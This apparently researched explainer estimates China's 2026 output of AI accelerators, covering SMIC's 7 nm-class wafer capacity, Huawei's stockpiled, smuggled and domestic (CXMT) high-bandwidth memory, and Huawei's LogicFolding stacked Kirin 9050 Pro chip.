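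A range of 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 is therefore about as precise as the public evidence allows, and Zhao's remarks support the lower half. The world's factories could process about 850,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2024, according to figures from the industry association SEMI reported in SMM's *SEMI*. SMIC's share would be 2% to 6%.

### Factories outside SMIC

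Some of the planned growth is in factories that SMIC doesn't own. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more would follow in 2026. Together they could surpass the output of SMIC's comparable lines at the time, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. Huawei said it had no plans for its own plants, and it is unclear who owns the three.

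Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs such factories through a network of related companies. They estimate that the network's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Tom's Hardware names two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, that are building pilot lines, some for processes beyond 10 nm.

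Buying equipment is much easier to detect than making chips with it. Even if the first Huawei plant opened on schedule, it wasn't a known source of 7 nm-class chips in March 2026. Some of the equipment may have gone to plants that make memory or older chips, or to Chinese toolmakers to copy. The spending shows that Huawei is serious about having its own supply, but it doesn't justify adding three factories' worth of wafers to the 2026 total.

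Hua Hong's plans are more concrete. Its foundry arm, Huali, is preparing a 7 nm line at Fab 6 in Shanghai, which makes 22 nm and 28 nm chips, according to the Reuters report carried by Dawn. Development began in 2025 with help from Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier. The chip designer Biren, which lost access to TSMC after Washington blacklisted it in 2023, is already using the line for test chips. In December 2025, Hua Hong's listed company announced that it would buy a controlling stake in Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) for technology and research.

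According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, its largest domestic competitor, under government orders. The licence gives Hua Hong SMIC's most valuable knowledge and can save it years of experiments with cell layouts and the order of processing steps. But it can't supply scanners, and Hua Hong would still have to tune each step on its own machines. If Hua Hong uses more Chinese tools than SMIC does, some of SMIC's settings won't carry over.

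Yield will therefore matter more than the number of wafers at first. If Hua Hong started 3,000 wafers a month, as it plans to by the end of 2026, and matched SMIC's assumed yield of 35% on 400 mm² dies, it could supply about 900,000 two-die packages a year. At a yield of 10%, which wouldn't be surprising for a new line, it could supply about 260,000. In either case, designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head would have another foundry to make their chips.

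### A nearly full foundry

SMIC's financial results seem to show an acute shortage of wafers. The company used 93.1% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2026 and 93.7% in the second (李, *受益AI需求外溢，中芯国际Q2营收突破30亿美元，净利暴增近4倍，Q3收入环比预增2%至4%*). Its average wafer price rose 5.7% in the second quarter, and it was negotiating price increases with customers whose products were in short supply (虎嗅网, *中芯国际2026年Q2营收破30亿美元，成熟制程受益AI需求逆势增长*, 2026). SMIC told customers to expect "fairer pricing" (James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter.

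But these figures cover all of SMIC's processes. Its total capacity in the second quarter was equivalent to about 1.1 million 200 mm wafers a month, or roughly 490,000 at 300 mm. Even 45,000 advanced wafers a month would be only about 9% of that, so the advanced lines could have been full or half empty without changing the company's average utilization much. Part of the price increase also came from selling a larger share of 300 mm wafers, which cost more than 200 mm ones.

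The AI demand that filled SMIC's factories was largely for chips other than accelerators. Zhao attributed the strong third quarter to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). An AI server needs many of these alongside its accelerators, and SMIC makes them mostly with older processes. Foreign foundries have been cutting capacity for such chips, which sends more orders to SMIC.

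This demand can still make accelerators scarcer. SMIC could move immersion scanners from its 28 nm lines to N+3, but doing so gives up more revenue when those lines are full and prices are rising. The pressure may also last. Zhao said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that continues until the middle or second half of 2028.

### Phones, Ascend and everyone else

Huawei is SMIC's largest customer for 7 nm chips, and it needs them for phones as well as accelerators. A wafer holds about 459 phone dies of 137 mm², of which 321 work if the yield is 70%. Making a million Ascend 950s at a 35% yield would use wafers that could otherwise supply nearly 13 million phones, and making a million 910Cs at an 18% yield would use enough wafers for about 45 million phones.

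Phone chips have therefore been the better business. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC devotes a fairly small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend dies because its poor yields affect small processors less. They argue that Huawei could cut back on phone chips without harming China, since TSMC can make chips for Oppo and Xiaomi. Huawei can't use TSMC, so it would have fewer phones to sell. SMIC would also lose some of the best products for improving its process, because small dies produce plenty of working chips while a process is still immature, and a foundry learns from every wafer it runs.

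Smartphones' share of SMIC's wafer revenue fell from 25.2% to 16.9% in the year to mid-2026, as 李 notes. The drop would fit a shift of advanced wafers from phones to accelerators, but the smartphone category also includes many older chips, and 虎嗅网 points to weak phone sales caused by expensive memory.

Patel and colleagues believe Huawei relieves some of the pressure on SMIC's capacity by ordering its network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through other companies. If they are right, a crackdown on these orders would also reduce the supply of accelerators, because SMIC would have to make the switches and processors itself.

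Other designers also want SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers. Cambricon aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025, including up to 300,000 of its Siyuan 590 and 690 chips from SMIC's N+2 process. If Cambricon's dies are about as large as the 910C's and 20% of them work, those 300,000 chips need about 1,600 wafers a month, or twice that if each chip contains two dies. SMIC could supply that many wafers, but Tom's Hardware points out that it would have to take them from other important customers. In July 2026 Liang and Li counted 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity.

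### Are wafers the bottleneck?

Liang and Li call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips, but that comparison doesn't cover memory. Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that SMIC would have enough capacity for Ascend by the end of the year and that memory would limit Huawei's production instead. They calculated that, with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

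That calculation relies on Patel and colleagues' high estimate of SMIC's capacity. Five million 910Cs a year need 10 million working dies, which at a yield of 40% means 26,000 wafers a month. This is 43% of the 60,000 they expected SMIC to have in 2026, but more than all of China's 7 nm-class production according to Nikkei. Patel and colleagues also write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies per month. They must mean per year, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of that size, including defective ones.

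Their conclusion doesn't depend on that much capacity, however, because Huawei's plans are smaller. Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including some already in stock, according to IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society. Making all of them new would take about 2,600 wafers a month for 400 mm² dies with a 35% yield, or 9,400 for the 910C's dies at 18%. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just over a million Ascend 950s of both versions, which would take about 3,500 wafers a month, somewhat more than the lower estimate.

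Phones probably need more than that. If the 100 million Kirin products that Huawei says it has shipped since 2023 all had dies like the Kirin 9020's, and 70% of the dies worked, SMIC would have had to start about 8,000 wafers a month on average. Adding 3,500 for the Ascend 950 and 1,600 to 3,100 for Cambricon's two large chips gives a total of 13,000 to 15,000. If the 950's yield were half what is assumed here, the total would be 17,000 to 18,000.

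SMIC could easily meet this demand and still serve the other designers with 45,000 or more wafers a month, but it would have little left for them with fewer than 20,000. Huawei would probably get enough wafers in either case, since it is the largest customer and could make fewer phones. Memory is therefore the more likely limit on Huawei's HBM-based accelerators, while wafers could well be the limit for its smaller rivals.

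China's requests in trade talks support the same conclusion. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because negotiators may ask for what they think they can get.

The balance also shifted in 2026. When Patel and colleagues wrote, Huawei still had a large stock of TSMC dies, which they expected to run out around the time Liang and Li later published their commentary. Huawei had also begun making the 950PR, which uses two SMIC logic dies but probably no HBM. The more Huawei relies on this chip, the sooner it will run short of wafers rather than HBM.

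## High-bandwidth memory

Three foreign companies make nearly all of the world's HBM. SK Hynix earned 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Since the US rule of December 2024 cut China off from most of this supply, Huawei has relied largely on a stockpile, while CXMT has been trying to produce a replacement.

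### How a factory builds a stack

An HBM stack has eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the accelerator. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe how production differs from that of ordinary DRAM. In simplified form:

1. The factory makes DRAM dies with space left free for vertical connections. It etches narrow holes deep into the silicon and fills them with metal.
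2. It attaches the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds down the back until the metal shows. The wafer is then only tens of micrometres thick.
3. It puts tiny solder bumps on both sides, tests the dies and cuts them apart.
4. It places good dies on the base die, one above another, and melts the bumps to join them.

More than 1,000 wires connect a stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, to the processor beside it, so the stack delivers a lot of data per second even though each wire is fairly slow.

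But the vertical connections take up space. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for the company's ordinary DRAM. A wafer of HBM therefore holds little more than half as much data, even if every die works.

Stacking then adds losses of its own, because one bad joint can ruin all the dies in the stack. In the simplest model,

stack yield = (yield per bond) ^ (number of bonds)

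If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of eight-die stacks and 89% of twelve-die stacks work. Real yields fall faster than this as stacks get taller. A slight tilt may be harmless after three layers but ruin the stack after ten, and the thin dies tend to warp and crack.

### Why generating text needs bandwidth

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read from memory all the active weights, which are the model parameters used in the calculation. It also reads the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation.

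Take a model that uses 40 billion weights for each token and stores each weight in one byte. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read 4 terabytes per second, so its top speed for a single user is

4,000 GB/s ÷ 40 GB = 100 tokens per second

The Ascend 950PR, which reads 1.6 terabytes per second, could generate only 40 tokens per second. More computing circuits wouldn't help either the 950PR or the 950DT. Each weight needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the 950 can do a quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The arithmetic for one token would take 0.08 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes the 950DT 10 milliseconds.

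Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. In this example, about 125 users would keep the circuits fully busy if the chip read only the weights. But the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each user, which grows with the conversation, so memory usually remains the limit.

Reading a prompt is different because the model can process all the tokens together. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the arithmetic would take 320 milliseconds, while even the 950PR could read the weights in 25 milliseconds, so faster memory would barely shorten the wait.

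### The stockpile of 2024

Patel and colleagues, in their 2025 study of Huawei's production, estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM ahead of the December 2024 rule, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung delivered 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its effective date. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, value that month's purchase at more than $1 billion.

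Most of these stacks hold 16 GB. The Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, so it needs eight of them:

13 million stacks ÷ 8 stacks per package ≈ 1.6 million packages

This is an upper limit, because other companies took some of the memory and Huawei lost some in packaging. Epoch AI allows for both when it estimates what Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

| | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Total stockpile | 13 million |
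| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including losses | 7.6 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining stacks would fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work at the assumed packaging yield of 80%. If the yield were 90%, Huawei would have used less memory before 2026 and would lose less afterwards, so it could still make about 410,000 working 910Cs.

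Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. These estimates are closer than they look. Patel and colleagues count more accelerators for 2024 and 2025, about 1.3 million in all. If all of those used memory from the stockpile, then with Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's share and losses, the remaining memory would be enough for fewer than 60,000 working 910Cs. On either estimate, Huawei should have had little foreign HBM left by December 2026.

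Huawei can't simply use the leftover stacks in newer chips. Most are HBM2E, an older and slower generation, and the smaller version of the 950DT needs four stacks of 24 GB each. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Huawei keeps building 910Cs until it uses up the old memory.

### Smuggled memory

Some foreign HBM has reportedly reached China since the rule took effect. The rule covered separate stacks but not memory already built into a permitted chip. According to Grunewald and Akula, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this gap in late 2024 and early 2025 by attaching Samsung memory to very simple processors, from which Chinese buyers could recover it.

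By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that this particular trade had stopped, because the revenues of the companies involved had returned to normal, but they did not rule out other routes. In June 2026, Wang, Xie and Patel wrote in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (SemiAnalysis) that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3, partly through offices and partners in other countries. In October, Reuters' sources said that memory from unofficial channels could cost several times more.

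Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much HBM was smuggled from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part. It treats all revenue above a normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. This gives enough memory for 80,000 units of the 950DT in 2026. The memory smuggled in 2025 would also have left enough stockpiled memory for another 150,000 910Cs, bringing Epoch AI's total for that chip in 2026 to 430,000.

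Epoch AI calls these figures highly speculative, and revenue is a poor measure of smuggling. CXMT's average DRAM price rose by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, so a distributor's sales could jump without any illegal shipments. The estimate also depends on the assumed price of smuggled HBM. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough for only 27,000 accelerators. The true amount could also be higher, because the accounts of two distributors don't include what other sellers shipped.

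### CXMT's slow start

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of global revenue, but it has used very few of its wafers for HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate its capacity as follows:

| End of year | HBM wafer starts per month (wspm) | All DRAM (wspm) | Share used for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
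| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

The later rows are forecasts, and an earlier forecast from the same firm was far too high. In August 2025, Patel, Xie and Bennett expected CXMT's capacity for making vertical connections to match Micron's by the end of the year. Wang and colleagues now put CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers in 2025 at 1%.

CXMT has a good commercial reason to hold back on HBM. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce that the company's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM. The company's listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM. The forecast of 100,000 wafers a month therefore assumes that the government will push CXMT to make a less profitable product.

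Huawei also has its own supplier, XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan. Another Chinese company, SJSemi, does the packaging. Both were working at research scale in August 2025, according to Patel, Xie and Bennett. Epoch AI assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

CXMT has also had trouble moving to newer generations. Grunewald and Akula note that in early 2026 it was making HBM2, which South Korean companies first produced in 2016. Han and Li reported in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that it had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei in autumn 2025. But Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reported that HBM3 had been delayed to the second half of 2026, and in June Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip it and concentrate on HBM3E.

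Around the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, a trial stage before full approval, and said mass production could follow in 2027.

In late October, Reuters reported more details from two people familiar with the matter. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT was going ahead anyway because its customers were short of memory. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had already raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

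The reported yield is close to the total of about 25% that Wang and colleagues had assumed for eight-die HBM3, with 35% of the DRAM dies passing their tests and 70% of the stacks surviving assembly. They describe stacking as CXMT's main obstacle, but in their model the company loses more at the wafer stage. HBM dies fail more often than ordinary ones because they are larger and have to carry power to the layers above them. Taller stacks could change the balance between wafer and stacking losses. A stacking yield of 70% over eight bonds means that 95.6% of bonds succeed, and at that rate only 59% of twelve-die stacks would work.

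Speed may also be a problem. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. The 950DT gets its 4 terabytes per second from four stacks. That is 1 terabyte per second per stack, the same as Nvidia's Blackwell, which has eight stacks. Wang and colleagues think Huawei and CXMT can make up the difference with a custom design that departs from the industry's standard connection.

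### From memory wafers to accelerators

Most of the forecast increase to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 would come too late for that year's accelerators. Epoch AI uses a five-month lag between memory wafer and accelerator, so 2026 accelerators depend on wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. Packaging probably accounts for about two of those months, since Epoch AI assumes in its data on American designers that HBM enters packaging eight weeks before the chip ships.

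The number of dies per wafer follows from their size. A 24 GB stack of eight dies needs 24 gigabits per die, which takes up 150 mm² at the density of SK Hynix's HBM3. About 417 such dies fit on a wafer. The rest of the calculation combines Epoch AI's inputs with the yields from Wang and colleagues:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers | Steady growth from zero to 5,000 wspm during 2025 and to 30,000 during 2026 | 106,000 wafers |
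| Huawei's supply | 75% of CXMT's wafers, plus all of XMC's | 90,000 wafers |
| Working dies | 417 per wafer, 35% yield | 13.1 million dies |
| Working stacks | Eight dies each, 70% yield | 1.15 million stacks |
| Finished 950DTs | Four stacks each, 80% yield | 230,000 accelerators |

Epoch AI's estimate is 240,000. Ignoring the delay and assuming 30,000 wafers a month for the whole year would give about 780,000. Yield matters as much as timing, since a total memory yield of 70%, like SK Hynix's, would nearly triple the output from the same wafers.

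The calculation is for the 96 GB version of the 950DT. Huawei lists it with the same bandwidth as the 144 GB version, which suggests that both have four working stacks and that the smaller one uses stacks of eight dies instead of twelve. A 144 GB chip with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship the 96 GB version in 2026 because eight-die stacks are easier for CXMT to make. With twelve-die stacks and the same success rate per bond, the wafers in the table would be enough for only about 130,000 accelerators.

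Other estimates of China's HBM output in 2026 vary widely. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT. Grunewald and Akula expected 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. They must mean stacks, because those accelerators would need 4.8 million stacks and 7 million single dies would make fewer than 900,000.

News from the end of the year favours the low estimates. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Even Epoch AI's 240,000 may be too high for 2026, since it would require about a million good stacks. The HBM3E that CXMT planned to make in November and December would mostly go into accelerators finished in 2027. However, Downing also reports, without naming the manufacturer, that Huawei is shipping its own HBM,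 so some production may have gone unnoticed, or some of the memory may be foreign.

### Two kinds of memory for one chip

Huawei has responded to the shortage by giving different memory to the two versions of the Ascend 950, the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for generating text.

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB |
| Bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
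| Likely type | Mostly HBM2E | Similar to LPDDR | HBM3 or better |
| Volume production | 2025 | From early 2026 | Planned for late 2026 |

LPDDR is the low-power DRAM used in phones, and CXMT already makes it in large quantities. Epoch AI gives several reasons to think the 950PR uses something similar. The chip has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth. In a picture supposedly of the 950PR, there are large modules above and below the logic dies that appear to be memory. They are too far away to be HBM, which has to sit right beside the processor. Huawei was also already mass-producing the chip in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM.

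The planned volume also suggests that these chips don't use HBM. Huawei reportedly intended to ship 750,000 of them in 2026. With HBM, they would need 4 million stacks of 24 GB, several times Huawei's supply for the whole year as calculated above. A bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second doesn't require HBM, since Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 reaches about the same speed with graphics memory.

All of this evidence is indirect, and the picture may not be genuine. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that falls between LPDDR and HBM. A teardown would settle the question.

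In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and for serving them at scale. Dividing the work between two chips partly answers this objection, but the 950PR then needs a partner with faster memory to generate the replies. Epoch AI expects 320,000 units of the 950DT in 2026, including those with smuggled memory, compared with 750,000 of the 950PR. Huawei's customers could also use 910Cs to generate text. Without enough 950DTs or 910Cs, some 950PRs would have to do work their memory is too slow for.

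Huawei doesn't seem to plan on using slower memory for long, as the specifications in its roadmap through 2029 all call for high bandwidth. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought its next high-bandwidth chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. With a five-month lag between starting memory wafers and finishing the accelerator, any 960DTs finished that quarter with Chinese HBM would need wafers started between August and October 2026, when CXMT was still discarding or reworking most of its HBM3E.

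## Stacking logic to recover density

Huawei can put more transistors into a chip without waiting for SMIC to shrink them, either by placing more dies side by side in a package or by bonding dies on top of each other. Its accelerators will rely on side-by-side dies through 2029, while Huawei tries out stacked logic in phones.

### Side by side or face to face

Side-by-side dies sit on an interposer, as in the Ascend 950, and packages are getting bigger to hold more of them. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans to expand its packages from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. But each die exchanges data through its edges. Doubling the length of those edges quadruples the die's area, so the space for computing circuits grows faster than the space for connections to memory and other dies.

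When two dies face each other, connections can cover the whole surface. HBM makers join dies with solder bumps, which must be far enough apart that melted solder doesn't bridge them. Hybrid bonding needs no solder. The factory polishes both surfaces until their copper pads are almost level with the surrounding insulator, lines up the pads and presses the surfaces together. The insulator sticks first, and heating then makes the copper expand and fuse.

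Huawei says the pads must be less than 2 µm apart and aligned to within 0.5 µm, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era*. A square millimetre holds 250,000 pads at a pitch of 2 µm, compared with 625 solder bumps at 40 µm. The Kirin 9030's second-highest metal layer has a pitch of 1.92 µm, so pads at a similar pitch work almost like another layer of wiring. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* explains that designers can then divide a chip into units smaller than whole blocks.

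KOCPC's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026) says that Huawei has surpassed TSMC and Intel, but the 1.5 µm in its title is 1,500 nm and can only describe the connections between dies.

### How LogicFolding shortens wires

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting one logic block, such as a processor core, across two or more bonded dies. AMD already sells stacked chips but divides them differently, as Ahmad and Wagner explain. AMD's V-Cache adds cache memory above or below a processor, and its MI350X accelerator puts computing dies on top of dies that handle cache and connections.

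A chip's clock can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, and the delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Designers therefore break up long wires with buffers, which take up space and use power. If Huawei folds a square block onto two layers, each layer has half the area and sides 71% as long (1 ÷ √2). A wire across the block is then 29% shorter, and without buffers its delay falls by half. Some wires shrink much more because the circuits they connect end up directly above each other.

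Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presents LogicFolding as part of a broader principle called tau scaling. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) proposes measuring progress by the time a system needs to move and process data, from a single transistor to a data centre. Other companies call this approach system-technology co-optimisation.

Nvidia and TSMC replied that the industry had been stacking chips this way for a decade, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's chip design vision faces reality check* (2026). That is true of stacking in general, but dividing the logic as finely as Huawei proposes is more original. Huawei's first product divides the logic less finely than the name suggests.

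### The first folded phone chip

Huawei says the Kirin 9050 Pro has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than the Kirin 9030 Pro and a 13% higher peak clock speed. It also says the CPU's performance cores use 41% less power, and IT之家 reports Huawei's figures for the graphics processor (58% less) and the AI processor (66% less). All three reductions are at equal performance, so a phone that runs at the higher clock speed loses part of the saving.

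Folding probably accounts for only part of these savings. Huawei also doubled the number of graphics units, and a larger graphics processor can do the same work at a lower clock speed and voltage.

Huawei's comparisons between whole phones are even harder to interpret. According to TrendForce, Huawei claims that a phone with the folded chip has 24% more single-core performance than one with the older Kirin 9020. A clock speed of 3.1 GHz, which Huawei had tested in its laboratory, would also be exactly 24% above the 9020's 2.5 GHz, and 13% above the 9030's 2.75 GHz. The core therefore seems to gain speed almost entirely from its clock, and Huawei had already achieved part of that increase without folding. By Huawei's measure, the Mate 90 Pro Max, which has the folded chip, is 31% faster than its predecessor, but the standard Mate 90 gained 27% with an unfolded Kirin 9030.

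Independent teardowns confirm that the chip is stacked. Kurnal's photographs show two dies of the same size, 11.13 × 10.84 mm. The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut through the chip, and Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that hybrid bonds join the copper of the two dies. Most of the prime core's execution units are on the upper die, with its caches directly below the circuits that load and store data. The graphics processor, AI processor and modem also span both dies.

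Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, notes that the lower die of the Kirin 9050 Pro is mostly cache and input/output circuits. The chip is thus between AMD's V-Cache and the full version of LogicFolding. It splits a core at a finer level than V-Cache does, but leaves most computing logic on one layer.

Analysts at Bernstein nevertheless call the chip an underestimated breakthrough and think it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. Qualcomm's reported decision to license the patents also suggests the idea has commercial value, though it doesn't show whether Huawei can use the idea in a large accelerator.

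### More per footprint, less per wafer

Huawei adds up the transistors on all layers and divides by the area of one. By this measure density rose from 155 to 238 MTr/mm², but the chip also uses twice as much silicon as its footprint suggests. Counting both dies gives 241 mm², compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030:

| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density per footprint, Huawei's count (MTr/mm²) | 155 | 238 | +54% |
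| Total silicon (mm²) | 140 | 241 | +72% |
| Implied transistors (billions) | 21.7 | 28.7 | +32% |
| Transistors per mm² of silicon (millions) | 155 | 119 | −23% |

The folded chip gets fewer transistors from each wafer. One reason is that the lower die apparently comes from the older N+2 process. Another is that power and signals reach the upper die through holes in the lower one, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). Geekerwan counted about 80,000 of them, and the space around them takes up about 8% of the lower die. Stacking can make each chip faster and more efficient, but it doesn't give Huawei more transistors from a limited supply of wafers.

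Huawei's unusual way of counting transistors makes its roadmap look still denser. Ahmad and Wagner converted the figures to Bohr density, again adding up the layers:

| Year | Huawei's count | Normalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 114 | 1.36 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 | 1.36 |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 | 1.36 |

Because the ratio is constant, the conversion changes comparisons with other companies but not the growth that Huawei promises. Huawei says its chips will reach a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but the transistors would still be much larger than those of a real 1.4 nm process. Epoch AI expects such a chip to be less efficient and more expensive, with a lower yield.

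The same method also makes AMD's stacked chips look extremely dense. The MI450X of 2026 stacks a die made on TSMC's N2 process on one made on N3P. Adding the densities of the two processes gives about 460 MTr/mm², 56% more than Huawei's normalised target for 2031. This is a theoretical maximum because it assumes both dies are full of tightly packed logic, when one of them is for cache and connections.

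Huawei's roadmap has density growing by only about 5% a year between 2026 and 2030. Epoch AI attributes this to the limit of two layers, which can hold at most twice as much as one, or about 310 on Huawei's scale, so Huawei would spend those years moving more of the chip into the folded design. The 37% jump in 2031 would need a denser process or a third layer. Two layers of the projected N+4 process would reach a Bohr density of 276, just short of the target of 295, while two layers of N+5 or three of N+3 would exceed it. Ahmad and Wagner also think SMIC may have some EUV by then.

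### The yield of a stack

If Huawei bonds dies without testing them first, a two-die stack works only when both dies work. With Epoch AI's yield of 70% for phone dies, about half of the stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, so only 1% to 2% of stacks made from them would work.

Testing first avoids this multiplication because the factory can bond good dies only to other good dies. The table ignores losses from the bonding itself:

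| Area of each die | Working dies | Good stacks from 100 untested pairs | Good stacks from the same dies, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49 | 70 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12 | 35 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1–2 | 12 |

For the largest dies, testing increases output about eightfold, but 88% of them are still wasted. Huawei would do better to stack smaller dies or switch off faulty cores, as is done in ordinary accelerators.

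The bonding method determines whether a factory can choose which dies to stack. In die-to-wafer bonding, a machine picks up tested dies one at a time and places them on good positions on another wafer. Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins two whole wafers before they are cut, so a good die may land on a bad one. It makes precise alignment easier but requires both dies to be the same size. The Kirin 9050 Pro's dies are the same size, and Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on wafer-to-wafer machines.

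If Huawei does use that method, the folded chip takes more than twice as many wafers as the Kirin 9030 for the same number of working chips. Assuming Epoch AI's defect density, one wafer yields about 310 working Kirin 9030s, while two bonded wafers yield about 280 working Kirin 9050 Pros, or 140 per wafer. Low yield could be one reason Huawei reserves the chip for its most expensive phones.

LogicFolding also makes testing harder. A die that holds half of a core can't run a program by itself, so designers have to add circuits that check each half separately. The vertical connections (TSVs) can fail too. If one in a million TSVs were faulty, about 8% of chips with 80,000 TSVs would have at least one faulty connection. Huawei says it has achieved very low failure rates and can repair most faults with spare connections.

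### Heat and power

Stacking concentrates heat. Two dies that each produce 200 watts have twice as much cooling surface side by side as they do stacked. In a stack, the heat from one die also has to pass through the other.

Tingbo He answered this objection in September with *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), which argues that moving data uses most of a chip's energy, so shorter wires produce less heat. Huawei's figures support this for the phone chip. If a performance core uses 41% less power and density rises by 54%, the heat per square millimetre of footprint falls by 9% (0.59 × 1.54 ≈ 0.91). But this holds only at equal performance, and Huawei needs its accelerators to become much faster, which would use up the saving.

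Phone chips are also much easier to stack than AI accelerators because they use less power. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend hundreds. A 400-watt stack with a 400 mm² footprint would produce about twelve times as much heat per square millimetre as the Kirin 9050 Pro at 10 watts. At the same voltage, it would also need about twelve times as much current per square millimetre. Much of that current would have to pass through the lower die, where the extra TSVs would leave less room for circuits.

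Huawei has plans to reduce these drawbacks. TrendForce reports that the second version of He's paper on tau scaling proposes ending the TSVs at the M6 metal layer instead of higher up, which would free more than 30% of the routing resources. The paper also proposes bonding at lower temperatures, which would make it easier to add a third layer. Folded designs also need new design software, because ordinary tools lay out a chip on one plane. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype.

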